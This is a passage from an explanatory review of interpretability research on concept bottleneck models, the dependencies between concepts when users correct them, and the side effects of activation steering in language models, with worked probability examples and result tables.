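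More separation doesn't always bring latents closer to a person's concepts. In *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (2021), Liu, Thermos and colleagues studied models that divide an image into content, such as the positions of body parts, and style, such as colour and texture. They measured the dependence between the two on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the decoder in a model that locates body parts lowered the dependence from 0.65 to 0.25 in one version and 0.36 in another. The accuracy score also fell, from 0.71 to 0.58 and 0.64 respectively, and the content became harder to interpret. Removing another constraint raised the dependence to 0.76 and lowered accuracy to 0.47, so too little separation also did harm.

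Liu and colleagues judged interpretability by checking whether different objects or body parts appeared in different content maps, without asking users. They also found that strict limits on the content maps made the maps more readable. The results are therefore a reason not to measure readability by how independent content and style are, but they don't show that mixing the two helps people.

### Correcting one concept at a time

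Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, let a user correct the named concepts that the model uses to make a prediction. If a model that identifies birds gets the wing colour or beak shape wrong, for example, the user can enter the right value, and the model then predicts the species again.

The original design predicts each concept from the image separately:

p(c₁, …, c_C | image) = p(c₁ | image) × … × p(c_C | image)

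*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the drawback with a yellow warbler. If a user tells the model that the bird's main colour is yellow, the model should also raise the predicted probability of a yellow crown, but the original design leaves it unchanged. According to *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), users may then have to correct related concepts one by one.

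Several newer designs model the dependencies:

| Design | How it relates concepts | What happens after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | It doesn't | Only the corrected concept changes |
| Autoregressive | It predicts concepts in a fixed order, using the earlier ones | Later concepts change directly, but updating earlier ones requires sampling |
| Stochastic | It gives the concepts' scores a joint bell curve | Correlated concepts change too |
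| Energy-based | It scores how well an image, its concepts and an answer fit together | The model searches again for values that fit |
| Latent-class | It uses hidden classes, each with a typical set of concepts | The classes become more or less likely, which changes the other concepts |
| Causal graph | It links concepts with arrows | The change spreads through the graph |

In the stochastic design, each concept has a score that the model converts into a probability. Correcting concept A changes the expected score of concept B by

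cov(A, B) / var(A) × change in the score of A

If the scores for "tall" and "long feet" have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, raising the "long feet" score by 2 raises the "tall" score by 1.6.

The latent-class design can use body build, as in the earlier example. Suppose a photograph gives no clue to someone's build, so "large" and "small" are equally likely. If the user confirms that the person has long feet, the probability of a large build rises to 87.5%. The probability that the person is tall then rises from 50% to 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1, or 80%.

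*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* measures how much such updates help on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. At each step, a program chose the concept whose probability was closest to 50% and replaced it with the true value:

| Design | Correct species before corrections | After five corrections | Average gain per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67.3% | 76.8% | 1.9 points |
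| Stochastic | 69.9% | 87.5% | 3.5 points |
| Latent-class | 72.4% | 96.9% | 4.9 points |

The bird data are unusually favourable because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. This allows at most 200 combinations of concepts, so eight well-chosen yes-or-no answers could in principle identify any species. Gains were smaller on photographs of 100 kinds of everyday object and animal. Averaged over the whole series of corrections, accuracy was 45.2% for the independent design, 47.6% to 48.5% for two stochastic versions and 51.0% for the latent-class design. In a control test, the latent-class model had only one class, which makes its concepts independent. Its average fell from 51.2% to 44.8%, so the hidden classes account for most of the gain.

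The choice of concepts to correct also matters. On the birds, the stochastic model reached 87.9% after five corrections of its most uncertain concepts, compared with 76.1% after five random corrections. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an earlier selection rule that halved prediction errors after an average of 12 corrections, compared with 43 for random choices.

Modelling dependencies made less difference to accuracy before any corrections. In Vandenhirtz and colleagues' tests on the bird dataset, accuracy was 67.7% for the independent design, 69.2% for the autoregressive one and 69.9% for the better stochastic version. The autoregressive model also took 15 times as long to make predictions. The better stochastic version learned different correlations for each image. The other stochastic version was slightly less accurate, at 68.2%, but it used one table of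 correlations for the whole dataset, which a person can inspect.

### When a correction spreads an error

Suppose the user is wrong and the person in the photograph has short feet. An independent model would have the wrong foot length but would still assign equal probabilities to "tall" and "short". The latent-class model would also have the wrong foot length, and it would put the chance of being tall at 80%, when the correct figure for someone with short feet is 20%.

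*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests this by reversing some of the simulated user's answers. These are the average accuracies over the whole series of corrections on the birds:

| Design | No wrong answers | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 96.0% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| Stochastic | 98.0% | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Latent-class | 99.3% | 95.9% | 82.3% |
| Latent-class, allowing for wrong answers | | 97.4% | 93.7% |

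When 20% of the answers were wrong, modelling the dependencies no longer helped unless the model also allowed for mistakes. In the last row, the model treats each answer as evidence that may be wrong. In the height example, "long feet" would then raise the chance of being tall to 68% instead of 80% at the same error rate. The model can also compare answers, so an answer that doesn't fit the others has little effect. But the test gave the model the true error rate, which a designer would have to estimate for real users.

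Errors can also come from the update itself. On the photographs of everyday objects and animals, the stochastic model became less accurate after the first few corrections, even though they were true. The paper attributes this to the model moving the corrected concept's score too far when that score was very uncertain, which moves the other scores as well.

A learned correlation may also stop holding. If height and foot length were unrelated in a new population, a model trained on the old one would still raise its estimate of the chance of being tall to 80% after someone confirmed long feet. Correcting its estimate of height could also change its prediction of sex, which is the kind of dependence behind Träuble and colleagues' fairness results. A model that treats the features as independent avoids these errors, but it also loses the benefit when the correlation holds.

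### Side effects of steering

People can also edit a language model's behaviour by steering it, as in the PolySAE test. That test didn't measure changes beyond the target word, but researchers who have measured them usually find side effects.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders and simple classifiers on two small language models, using sentences generated with four known properties: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features responded to only one property, although each property was usually spread over about ten features. The features therefore looked well separated on the standard scores, but steering the best feature for one property often changed several other properties.

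The features hardly interacted, since steering two of them together had roughly the sum of their separate effects. But steering one feature could still change several properties. So even when features respond to different properties of text, a user may not be able to control those properties separately. This limits what someone who wants to edit a model can learn from the usual disentanglement scores.

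In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues studied 67 behaviours in three open models, including conciseness, thoroughness and refusal. They steered one behaviour at a time at five strengths, and another language model scored the answers on all 67. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a reliable side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. These effects were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects aren't just a result of disturbing the model.

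One pattern, a trade-off between long, helpful answers and short ones, explained about 64% of the variation in the effects of steering. In ordinary answers, the main pattern explained only about 9% to 10% of the variation. This suggests that steering creates much of the coupling instead of reproducing relations already present in the model's behaviour. Averaging may explain part of the difference, though, because each measured effect is a mean over up to 96 prompts.

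### Fault or correct consequence?

A side effect can be right or wrong depending on what the user wants. With the first table of heights and feet, and no arrow from foot length to height, three similar requests have different correct results:

| Request | What should happen to height |
|---|---|
| Record that the person in this photograph has long feet | The chance that the person is tall rises from 50% to 80% |
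| Give this person longer feet | It stays the same |
| Generate typical people with long feet | 80% of them are tall |

Correcting a concept bottleneck model is the first kind of request. The user is reporting a fact, not changing the person described, although papers on these models call the correction an "intervention". The model should therefore update its estimates of both the causes and the effects of the corrected concept. A causal-graph model that spread corrections only along its arrows, from cause to effect, would miss some of this information. If height affects foot length, for example, learning that someone has long feet should make "tall" more likely.

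*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along one of two dimensions of cultural values and found that they also moved along the other. In legal scenarios, the unintended movement was 0.52 times the intended movement for a Llama model and 0.77 times for a Gemma model. The two dimensions have a correlation of 0.474 across countries in the World Values Survey, so someone who wants answers typical of a different country should expect both to move, though not necessarily by these amounts. The same movement would be a fault for someone who wants to change only one value.

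Other side effects are harder to defend. Nothing in the meaning of Mueller and colleagues' sentences requires a change of tense to alter sentiment. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering one model towards commonsense morality increased its bias, although the meaning of "morality" would suggest a decrease.

Ong and colleagues also found many pairs of behaviours in which steering either one affected the other. In 18% to 26% of these pairs, the two effects had opposite signs. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. A correlation is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this. A causal graph without loops can't either, because it allows at most one of two behaviours to affect the other. The behaviours may influence each other as the model writes, or the steering directions may represent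 more than the behaviours they are named after.

Broad and narrow concepts need another kind of asymmetry. Making a text about a dog should also make it about an animal, but making it about an animal needn't introduce a dog. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested directions for mathematical concepts in two reasoning models. When the researchers steered a broad concept in texts about a narrower one, related concepts moved more than unrelated ones in the models' activations, but the broad concept itself ranked only 17th to 48th of 136 by how far it moved. Strongly subtracting the broad concept raised the measured values of all the concepts instead of removing it and its narrower concepts. The text also changed much less than the activations, so the activations were a poor guide to what a user would see.

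A user may be able to work with side effects that they can predict. The usual check is whether two steering directions are similar, but similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured. Their method instead learns how a change spreads from one layer to later ones, using only text from the unsteered model, and then applies a classifier for each behaviour. For the side effects it flagged as large, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. The method therefore provides useful information about how features are related that the directions alone don't.
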